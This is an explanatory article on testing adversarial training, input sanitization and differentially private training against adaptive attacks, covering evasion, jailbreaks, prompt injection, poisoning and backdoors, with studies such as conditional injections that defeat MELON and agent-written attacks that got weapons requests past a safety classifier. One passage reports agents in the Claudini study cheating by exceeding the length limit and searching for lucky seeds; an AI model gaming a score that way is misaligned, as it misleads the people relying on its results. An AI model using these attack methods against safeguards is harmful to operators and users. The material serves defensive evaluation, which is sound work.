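# Testing adversarial training, input sanitization and differential privacy against adaptive attacks

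## The defenses, the attacks and what it means for a defense to hold

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. A model learns statistical patterns from data, and people who can alter its data or inputs can often exploit those patterns. Stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier classify it as a speed limit sign. A sentence hidden in a web page can make an AI assistant follow an attacker's instructions. The right questions can extract personal data from a model trained on it.

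Developers can limit the damage with measures outside the model, such as giving an assistant no way to send email. They can also build protections, called model-level defenses, into the model, its training or the processing of its inputs and outputs. Three of the best known are adversarial training, input sanitization and differentially private training. Red teams attack a system with its owner's consent to learn, before a malicious attacker does, whether such defenses work.

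### Three defenses and their claims

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks. Take a classifier of road signs. At each training step the developer's software takes a photo of a stop sign, searches for a small alteration that makes the current model call it something else, and trains the model on the altered photo with the correct label. In symbols, the developer looks for model parameters θ that minimize the average, over training examples (x, y), of

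max L(θ; x + d, y) over all alterations d with ‖d‖ ≤ r

Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and r is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. For a language model, the developer collects prompts that drew out forbidden answers and trains the model to refuse them. The claim is that the model will rarely fail on changes within r, or on attacks like those in its training. The claim does not cover larger changes or other kinds of change. Even within r, it needs testing, because the software only approximates the worst change.

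Input sanitization works on the input before it reaches the model. Suppose a company runs an assistant that summarizes incoming email. A filter checks each message for sentences that read like instructions to an AI, and deletes them or blocks the message. Other versions rewrite everything, by paraphrasing a prompt or removing noise from an image, in the hope that a finely tuned attack will not survive. The developer is really making two claims: that attacks stop working after the cleaning, and that ordinary inputs come through mostly unharmed. A filter that blocks everything makes the first claim true and is useless. (Researchers also use "sanitization" for removing suspicious records from a training set, which is a defense against poisoning.)

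Differentially private training limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis. The most common algorithm, DP-SGD, caps how far any one record can push the model at each training step and then adds random noise. Training would provably have been nearly as likely to produce the same model without any one record, and two privacy parameters, ε and δ, bound the difference. Smaller values mean a tighter limit on leakage. The guarantee does not cover facts about the patients as a group or stop someone from copying the model.

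### What attackers do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a shared vocabulary for attacks. It classifies them by type of system, stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to disrupt a service, force wrong outputs or obtain private information. With generative models, an attacker may also seek misuse, which means getting the model to produce what its owner has tried to prevent.

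Evasion attacks alter an input at the time of use to make the model err. Researchers usually find the alteration by optimization, using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input raise the error. Criminals may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The phishers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. A red team that tries only sophisticated attacks could miss the ones that criminals use.

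Jailbreaks and prompt injection are similar attacks on language models. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the model's restrictions. In prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the application developer's instructions. The attacker may be the user or a third party who plants the text in a document or web page that the model will read. When it is a third party, the user is often the victim. Both kinds of injection are possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

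Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training records to degrade the whole model, to change its answer on a few chosen inputs, or to plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave wrongly whenever a certain pattern appears in an input. This is plausible because developers scrape training data from across the web, and some published datasets are just lists of links. An attacker may be able to buy a domain on such a list and replace its content.

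Other attacks try to learn about the training data or the model itself. Membership inference means guessing whether a given record was in the training data, while training data extraction means recovering the records themselves. In model extraction, the attacker queries the model and uses the answers to learn its parameters or to build a copy that does the same task about as well. Copying is often a step toward another attack, since the attacker can study the copy at leisure and use it to prepare evasion attacks on the original.

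### The defenses that NIST regards as resilient

Vassilev and colleagues write that the field has a history of publishing evasion defenses that stronger attacks soon broke. They name three families that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. Input sanitization is not among them. In randomized smoothing, the classifier votes over many noisy copies of an input, and a proof gives a radius within which no alteration can change the outcome of the vote. Formal verification uses logical solvers and related tools to prove that a network's output stays the same throughout a region of inputs.

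Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and it takes a lot of computation because the software must generate new attacks throughout training. Randomized smoothing also lowers accuracy, and it certifies only some of the test inputs. Formal verification scales poorly and handles only certain mathematical operations. Robustness also trades off against fairness. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure these properties together and to plot defenses against each other. If one defense is more robust and another more accurate, neither is better overall.

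Vassilev and colleagues have more confidence in differential privacy, which limits membership inference and data reconstruction by definition. But it makes models and statistics less accurate, and practitioners often recover some accuracy by choosing large privacy parameters. The 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61, which gives a weak theoretical guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues recommend auditing such systems with real attacks alongside the theoretical analysis.

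They offered no comparable list for language models. As of March 2025, they judged that existing mitigations did not fully protect against prompt injection, and they suggested designing applications on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

### Threat models and levels of access

Saying that a defense works means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. One attacker of the road-sign classifier might have its weights, a day of computing time and the ability to change every pixel very slightly. Another might have only a roll of stickers. A defense that holds against either attacker can still fail against the other.

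The limits should come from the setting. *AI security testing*, a chapter of guidance from the software-security nonprofit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project), tells testers to ask which inputs an attacker could feasibly create and get past the existing checks. If images come straight from a low-resolution camera, for example, an attacker has little chance of making precise changes to individual pixels.

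Access matters a great deal, and it comes in roughly three levels:

- With the weights, an attacker can compute gradients directly. This is white-box access.
- With output scores, such as a classifier's confidence in each label or a language model's probabilities for the next word, an attacker can nudge the input, watch the scores move and estimate the gradients from that.
- With the final output only, an attacker can still start from an input that the model gets wrong and move it step by step toward the original, keeping the wrong label all the way.

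An attacker who can see only a model's scores or final outputs has black-box access. Restricting attackers to this access gives limited protection, because Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The levels also overlap. OWASP gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photo. The tester skips the white-box attack, because nobody is likely to steal the weights, and a black-box search finds nothing harmful. But a database of horse photos with ages exists, and the attacker could plausibly be a machine-learning expert with a few days to spare. So the tester trains a substitute model on the database, attacks the substitute with full access to its weights, and tries the resulting images on the real model. One of them causes unacceptable harm, so the real model fails the test.

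### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

Cryptographers hold that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The same reasoning applies to defenses for machine learning models. Designs leak through publications, former employees and patient probing, and a developer can't easily change a model's design once it has leaked. Nobody can measure how long a design will stay secret, but red teams can measure what an informed attacker achieves. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justify them as a test against worst-case adversaries.

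An attacker can know how a defense is designed without having the model's weights. For example, an attacker who sees only final outputs may still know that a filter paraphrases inputs before they reach the model, and can design an attack with that in mind. Such an attack is adaptive, meaning that it is designed with knowledge of the defense or optimized on feedback from it. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs made without regard to the defense under test.

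Worst-case tests may exaggerate the danger to a system whose weights really are secret. OWASP lets testers skip the white-box attack when the attacker could not get the parameters, but says they should always assume the attacker knows the attack methods.

### What testers measure

The right measurement depends on the attack as well as the defense. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after every attack tried within the budget r. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the attacker's goals achieved, and it can be interpreted only alongside the number of attempts and the level of access. For membership inference, testers report the true positive rate (TPR, the share of real members the attack identifies) at a low false positive rate (FPR, the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members). They do this because an attack that can determine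 a few people's membership with near certainty is a serious breach, even if it does no better than chance on everyone else.

The table includes restrictions on outputs, such as hiding scores or filtering answers, because developers often use them alongside the three defenses. "Side effect" marks a defense that is not claimed to protect against an attack but may still change the result.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Input sanitization | Differentially private training | Output restrictions |
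|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Robust accuracy within r | Robust accuracy of filter and model together; FPR on clean inputs | Side effect: robust accuracy | Queries needed per success |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | ASR at a stated number of attempts | ASR through the whole pipeline; FPR on ordinary prompts | Side effect: ASR | ASR after output filtering |
| Poisoning | Side effect: ASR of the backdoor | TPR and FPR in finding poisoned records; ASR after training | ASR by number of poisoned records | Side effect: ASR of the backdoor |
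| Inference or extraction of training data | Side effect: TPR at low FPR | Side effect: TPR at low FPR | Lower bound on ε; TPR at low FPR | TPR at low FPR without scores |
| Copying the model | Side effect: queries needed | TPR and FPR in spotting suspicious queries | Side effect: queries needed | Queries needed for a copy of given quality |

In practice, testing these defenses is one part of a larger red-teaming exercise. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers four areas: the model, its implementation, the surrounding infrastructure and behavior at run time. The model phase includes attempts to bypass defenses built into the model, such as adversarial training and filtering, and OWASP asks for a written evaluation of those defenses. Separate guardrails and model firewalls come under implementation, so a test of input sanitization can belong to either area. OWASP has since released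 a longer manual, listed under *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, with an eight-phase method.

### One success, many failures

A developer who says that a defense holds is claiming that it stops every attack the threat model allows, so one successful attack refutes the claim. Failed attacks support it without proving it, and the support is stronger the harder the testers tried to break the defense.

People who test a defense often do not try very hard to break it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for AI agents. Defenses that looked strongest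 against a benchmark's fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. The earlier results may have been accurate as counts, but they were little evidence of how the defenses would perform against an attacker who adapts.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence for the filter, but not proof. If those attacks were independent draws from a fixed pool, the true leak rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But an adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent, and the figure doesn't cover methods this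 attacker never tried.

An attack refutes a defense's claim only if it stays within the threat model. If the claim covers changes of up to r, an image altered by more than r does not refute it. A single success refutes a claim that attacks never work, but testing a claim that they work less than 1% of the time requires counting successes over many attempts. Because language models answer with some randomness, OWASP advises testers to repeat each prompt, both to confirm a success and because a prompt that fails at first may work later.

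Some defenses come with a mathematical guarantee. If the proof behind randomized smoothing is right, no alteration within the certified radius can change the vote, however long an attacker searches. Testers can still ask whether the theorem applies. A certificate for small changes spread over the whole image may not protect against stickers, and a privacy guarantee for single records may not cover a patient who has fifty records in the hospital's data. The code may also contain a mistake. For differential privacy, testers can check for one directly by planting canaries, records made for the purpose, in the training data and measuring how reliably an attack can tell whether they were there. The result gives a statistical lower bound on ε. If the developer promised ε = 1 and the audit shows that ε is at least 3, then barring a statistical fluke, either the proof or the program is wrong.

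## Designing an attack around a known defense

To attack a defense adaptively, a tester has to work out why ordinary attacks fail against it and then build one that succeeds. Researchers developed this procedure while breaking image defenses between about 2017 and 2020, and testers of language models now follow much the same steps. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked 13 published defenses and recorded the whole process for each, from their first guesses on reading the defense's paper to the attack that worked.

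### The procedure

The tester first gets the defense to run and checks that it performs as its developers reported. This can take longer than the attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, mention a team that spent five times as long rebuilding a set of defenses as attacking them, and they ask developers to release both the code and the trained model. Running the code can also expose unreported problems. One of the 13 defenses combined three networks with a lot of internal randomness. When Tramèr and colleagues gave it the same unaltered image repeatedly, it misclassified the image 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the model failed.

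Next, the tester looks for the component that the claim depends on. For example, a detector called The Odds are Odd adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores change much. Its developers assumed that noise disturbs adversarial images more than natural ones. Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's test statistic into two parts. One is large when noise often changes the label, and the other is large when the classifier is unusually confident. Common attacks produce images that make one of these parts large, because some make the classifier extremely confident in a wrong label and others stop just past the boundary between two labels, where a little noise can change the label. An adversarial image would evade the detector if noise rarely changed its label and the classifier's confidence was ordinary.

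The tester then writes an objective, a number for the attack to maximize. The standard attack on image classifiers, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the update

x′ ← P(x′ + a·g)

g is the direction in which a small change to the image x′ raises the objective fastest, a is the step size, and P pulls the result back inside the perturbation budget r. The usual objective is the classifier's loss on the correct label, but this is often wrong for a defended system. The objective should cover the whole pipeline, including any cleaning or detection, and a higher value should always mean a stronger attack, because otherwise the attack can fail even with a perfect optimizer.

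The Odds are Odd detects attacks partly because raising the classifier's loss also makes it unusually confident in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image to make the classifier's scores for it match those for a natural image of another class. A close match gets the wrong label with an ordinary level of confidence. The Odds are Odd had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught only 17% of these images. When the attackers also averaged their objective over the detector's random noise, it caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier. The Odds are Odd had tested the same averaging with the usual objective and found little success, so the attack's success depended on the new objective.

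The next step is choosing an optimizer. With white-box access the natural choice is to follow gradients, but some defenses make them useless. A k-Winners-Take-All network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump. The developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training, with an r of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, where the developers had used at most 40, and found that the loss jumped around without improving steadily. They then estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, so the defense had made adversarial training worse.

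An attack may also fail because it stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to double the number of steps and check that success does not rise. Restarting from different random points also helps, and can often lower measured accuracy by 10% or more, according to Tramèr and colleagues. For commercial models, testers can state the budget in dollars, which gives stronger evidence than reporting only that some unspecified attacks failed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, does this for four leading models. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly any request, below an estimated $14,000.

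Testers can also test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes adapting the defended classifier to a new two-class problem in which adversarial examples are certain to exist. If the attack cannot find them, it is too weak, and its failure against the defense is little evidence that the defense is robust.

Finally, a person has to check successful attacks, because an attack can score well without achieving its goal. *The Attacker Moves Second* checked all of its attacks by hand. In one experiment, an attacker model was supposed to make a defended model output a target phrase, and it could choose both the phrase and the text around it. It learned that repeating a string many times made the defended model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but didn't show whether the defense worked.

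An expert can complete the whole procedure quickly. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) comes with a keystroke-by-keystroke recording of an attack that took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, and describes this time as typical.

### Gradient masking

k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose, but other defenses have done it by accident. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate masking with a simple example. Rounding an undefended classifier's scores very finely keeps them constant under tiny changes to the image, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. But the classifier makes the same mistakes as before, and an attacker can find them by making slightly larger changes and comparing the scores.

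In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defense's design can make gradients hard for an attacker to use. A step such as rounding may have no useful gradient. Random processing makes the gradient differ from one run to the next. Many rounds of computation can shrink the gradient almost to nothing or make it extremely large. Attackers can work around each of these, using methods such as substituting a smooth approximation for the rounding step when they compute gradients, or averaging over many random runs.

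Athalye and colleagues also list five symptoms:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many steps and recomputes the gradient each time.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- Unlimited perturbations do not reach 100% success, even though the attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of something else.
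- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

In all five cases, the attacker fails to benefit from an advantage, which suggests that something is wrong with the attack. The symptoms sometimes appear in the developers' own results. The original tests of the three-network defense used r = 0.5 on images whose pixels run from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn any image plain gray, yet the attacks did not bring accuracy down to 0%.

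A defense without these symptoms may still be masking gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They show that it misses some cases, which matters most for defenses that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

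### Image defenses from 2018 to 2020

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely, leaving accuracies of 0% to 9%, and one partially, leaving 55%. The other two defenses were forms of adversarial training. One of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, which was consistent with its developers' claims.

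In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist. They advised testers to attack the whole pipeline, to plot the success rate against the budget, raising the budget until the rate reaches 100%, to try at least one attack without gradients and one that uses only the final label, and to count an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. They also warned against following the list mechanically, because they thought a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time did not satisfy them all.

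Almost no new defenses came with an adaptive test in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 of the defenses they chose, reducing accuracy under attack to well below the original claims. They needed no new technical tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Developers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to the new one. The developers of 12 of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random, but they reported every defense they picked.

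The pattern has continued. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows that a defense had very little robustness even though its gradients looked meaningful to people, which its developers had cited as part of their evidence that it was robust. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists only adversarial training and randomized smoothing as withstanding adaptive tests.

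### The same idea for language models

Gradients help an attacker less with text than with images, because an attacker can't change a word by 1%, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the model's answer. Partly for this reason, many developers of language-model defenses went back to testing with fixed lists of old attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues, appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It describes adaptive attacks on language models as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each works on the defended system, selects the promising ones, and updates the method for proposing more. The team ran four versions of the loop.

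| Version | How it proposes texts | How it scores them | How it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Swaps in tokens (words or word pieces) that the gradient favors | The model's loss | Keeps the best swaps and repeats |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model writes a text, sees the result and tries again, for five rounds | A scoring function written for each defense | Adjusts the attacker model's weights toward what worked |
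| Search | A language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time | A second model gives comments and a score from 1 to 10 | Keeps a varied collection of the best attempts |
| People | Contestants write texts | An automatic check, with human judges for appeals | Contestants watch what the agent does and revise |

The 12 defenses fell into four groups: special prompts, training on attacks, filters, and schemes that depend on a secret. The team chose the attacks it thought most likely to succeed against each defense, and used gradients against only one defense. It kept each defense's original benchmark where it could, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defenses. The human attacks came from a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants did not know which defenses they might face.

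The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses. The team left out defenses that commit an agent to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. So the study does not show that every kind of defense against prompt injection fails.

Testing a defense with a fixed attack can be badly misleading. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, comes with a standard injection. On the team's test cases, this injection never worked against the model GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, while the search attack worked 75% of the time. A developer who tested a defense on GPT-5 Mini with the standard injection would have measured an ASR of 0% whether or not the defense worked.

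The search attack and the contest shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries to the target. People succeeded in all 29, counting a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. This comparison favors the people, because up to 500 of them attempted each scenario while the search ran only once, and its results vary a lot between runs. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Having hundreds of independent attackers may explain much of the gap.

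### What knowledge of the defense adds

MELON, another of the 12 defenses, shows what an attacker can gain from knowing the design. It protects AI agents that use tools by running the agent twice, first on the real task and then with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON flags the tool output as containing an injection.

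The search attack reached an ASR of 76% against MELON without any information about how the defense worked. By trial and error on the defended system, it found texts that triggered the action only in the real run. When the team gave the attacker model full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the model quickly began to write conditional injections, which tell the agent to act if it is doing the user's task and to behave normally if it is summarizing. ASR rose to 95%. Both figures are for one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the difference between them is about 15 of the 80 test cases. The reason for the improvement is still clear, because MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run, and its developers had published the design.

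### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses they studied. That was a fair conclusion about fixed attack programs, but an AI agent can read about a defense and write a new program to attack it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents can design attacks around known defenses. The agent receives a description of an image defense, usually the paper, along with the code, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark has 51 defense implementations from real research projects and 24 exercises from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyze. The best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. Scores on the exercises also did not reliably predict success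 on the real defenses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defenses, while Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%.

Research code is messy, and experts struggle with it too. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 papers that had public code and got the defenses from only 46 to run, usually giving up on the others after a few hours. Some of the defenses had already been broken in published papers, which the agents might have seen in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much. The scores date from 2025, and several generations of stronger models have come out since, so the scores are best read as a lower limit on what agents can do now.

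In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had agents invent general attack algorithms instead of breaking one defense at a time. Each agent began with a library of more than 30 published algorithms and their results. In each of about 100 rounds, it wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computing and studied the outcome. All of these algorithms need white-box access.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best agent-written algorithm got up to 80% of held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past it, while the best published algorithm managed 48%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the agents' algorithms had an attack success rate of 100%. The best earlier algorithm reached 82%, even after automatic tuning. The agents had developed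 the algorithms they used against Meta-SecAlign by forcing unrelated models to output random text. They had not studied this defense, so the gain came from better optimization.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse without the library, with a best loss of 2.12 instead of 0.12. The agents also cheated. Late in one run, an agent lengthened its attack text beyond the limit and searched for lucky random seeds, which improved its score in development but not on the held-out requests. Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defense should at least survive attacks of this kind. That seems a reasonable minimum when testers can use the model's weights, as long as nobody treats it as sufficient.

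Other automated attackers work without gradients. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defenses against prompt injection with automatically generated attacks. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten kept a fixed attack's success rate close to zero, but the generated attacks got through four of those five. Defenses built into the system around the model tended to hold up best. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) let language models attack other models over repeated rounds. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% when given 15 rounds. Pooling three different attacker models uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, at three times the cost. When a single automated attacker fails, many possible attacks therefore remain untested.

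Automated attacks can also be weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for AI agents, reports that AutoDojo did little better than the benchmark's original attacks on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper leaves AutoDojo out of its reported stress tests because surviving it would have been little evidence of the defense's strength.

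## Adversarial training in image classifiers

Adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks better than most image defenses, but the models it produces are only partly robust. Testers therefore want to know how much accuracy remains under the strongest attacks they can run, how much extra computing time the training took, and how much it reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

### The min-max objective

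Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, which puts the attacker's search for the worst change inside the developer's search for good parameters:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ r of L(θ; x + d, y) ]

where E is the average over training images.

If the inner maximum were small enough for an image, no change within the budget could make the model mislabel it. But training can only approximate that maximum by running an attack. Danskin's theorem, from optimization, implies that training on the attack's results lowers the worst-case loss if the attack finds the maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

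Suppose a small linear classifier multiplies three input numbers by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, adds a constant, and answers "stop sign" if the total score is above zero. One input scores 0.6, and an attacker may change each of its numbers by at most r. The most damaging change lowers the first and third numbers by r and raises the second by r, which lowers the score by r × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2), or r. The attack fails when r = 0.5, because the score only falls to 0.1, but succeeds when r = 0.7, because the score falls to −0.1. No other allowed change lowers the score more, so the classifier is provably robust on this input for any r below 0.6.

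An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each number in an image, while an ℓ2 budget limits the overall length of the change. Under an ℓ∞ budget, many tiny changes can add up to a large one, because even a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 numbers.

### Projected gradient descent

In the linear example, the attacker needs only the sign of each weight, and one step finds the worst change. In a neural network, the effect of changing a pixel depends on the rest of the image, so the best direction shifts as the attack proceeds. PGD handles this by taking many small steps. With an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

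1. Start from a random point within r of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and keep only its sign for each pixel value, which tells the attacker whether to raise or lower that value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step a in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Any value that has moved more than r from the original, or out of the valid range, returns to the nearest allowed value.
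5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. Then restart from another random point, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs produces a wrong label.

Suppose a pixel value is 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, with r = 8 and a = 2. The attack can change the value to anything from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient's sign is positive for two steps, the value rises to 107 and then 109, and the projection lowers it to 108.

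Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with this budget and step size, using seven attack steps per image. They did not restart the attack during training, because each image comes up many times, with a new random start each time. Restarts matter more in testing. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their model kept 93.2% accuracy against a 40-step attack from one start and 89.3% against 100-step attacks from 20 starts.

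Madry et al. tested whether PGD was missing image changes that would cause much higher loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence can't rule out rare, isolated points with a higher loss, but the conjecture has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 model. The model had 45.8% accuracy against their hardest attack, and a public version had 44.04% against a stronger set of attacks in 2020.

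The CIFAR-10 model was much more accurate when the attacker lacked direct access to it. It kept 64.2% accuracy when Mądry and colleagues prepared the attack on a separately trained copy of the network.

### Training on a single step

PGD takes a lot of computation, so developers have often tried to train on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one large step from the original image. When the attack is allowed to make large changes, this training can produce a model that resists FGSM and almost nothing else. FGSM generates a narrow range of altered images, and the network can learn to recognize those while remaining vulnerable to others nearby. Mądry and colleagues found that such networks had no robustness against PGD and did poorly on unaltered images.

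This is a form of gradient masking, since the gradient at the original image no longer leads to adversarial examples within the budget. A developer who tests the model with FGSM alone will not notice the problem. It is less severe with small budgets, because the loss is often nearly linear over such short distances, so FGSM finds nearly the same changes as PGD.

### AutoAttack and robust accuracy

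In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) point out that PGD itself can fail when its step size is poorly chosen or its loss stops providing useful gradients.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the model gives the correct label. If a developer multiplies all of a classifier's scores by 1,000, its labels stay the same, but the probability of the label it chooses becomes almost exactly 1. The gradient then rounds to zero, so PGD can't use it to decide how to change the image. Something similar happened with one CIFAR-10 model that classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. An attack using cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the same search algorithm with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%.

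Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form it is

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3)

where z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, and the ratio is positive only when the model chooses a wrong label.

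They combined two improved versions of PGD with two existing attacks in a package called AutoAttack, which runs with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** chooses its own step size. It starts with a step of 2r and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
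- **APGD with DLR** does the same with the new loss, and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again for nine labels. The attack succeeds if this change is within r.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches, watches the scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

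An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly after all four attacks. Suppose a model labels 850 of 1,000 clean images correctly. Attack A makes it mislabel 300 of these, and attack B makes it mislabel 100 others. Accuracy would be 55% under attack A alone and 75% under attack B alone. But an attacker can try both, so the model still labels only 450 images correctly, and robust accuracy is 45%. Averaging the two results would give 65%, which is the accuracy to expect against an attacker who picks one attack at random and doesn't try the other. Robust accuracy also counts the 150 images that the model mislabeled before any attack as errors, so the attacks' success rate is 400 of 850 images, or about 47%, rather than 55%.

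In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with accompanying software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test an adversarially trained model on 50 CIFAR-10 photos. The model classified 46 correctly before the attacks. APGD with cross-entropy caused errors on 19 of those, and APGD with DLR caused an error on one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack from a popular software library had left 58% correct.

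### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the one model where it did not give a lower figure, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the developers' result, which had taken 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. For models with random components, accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

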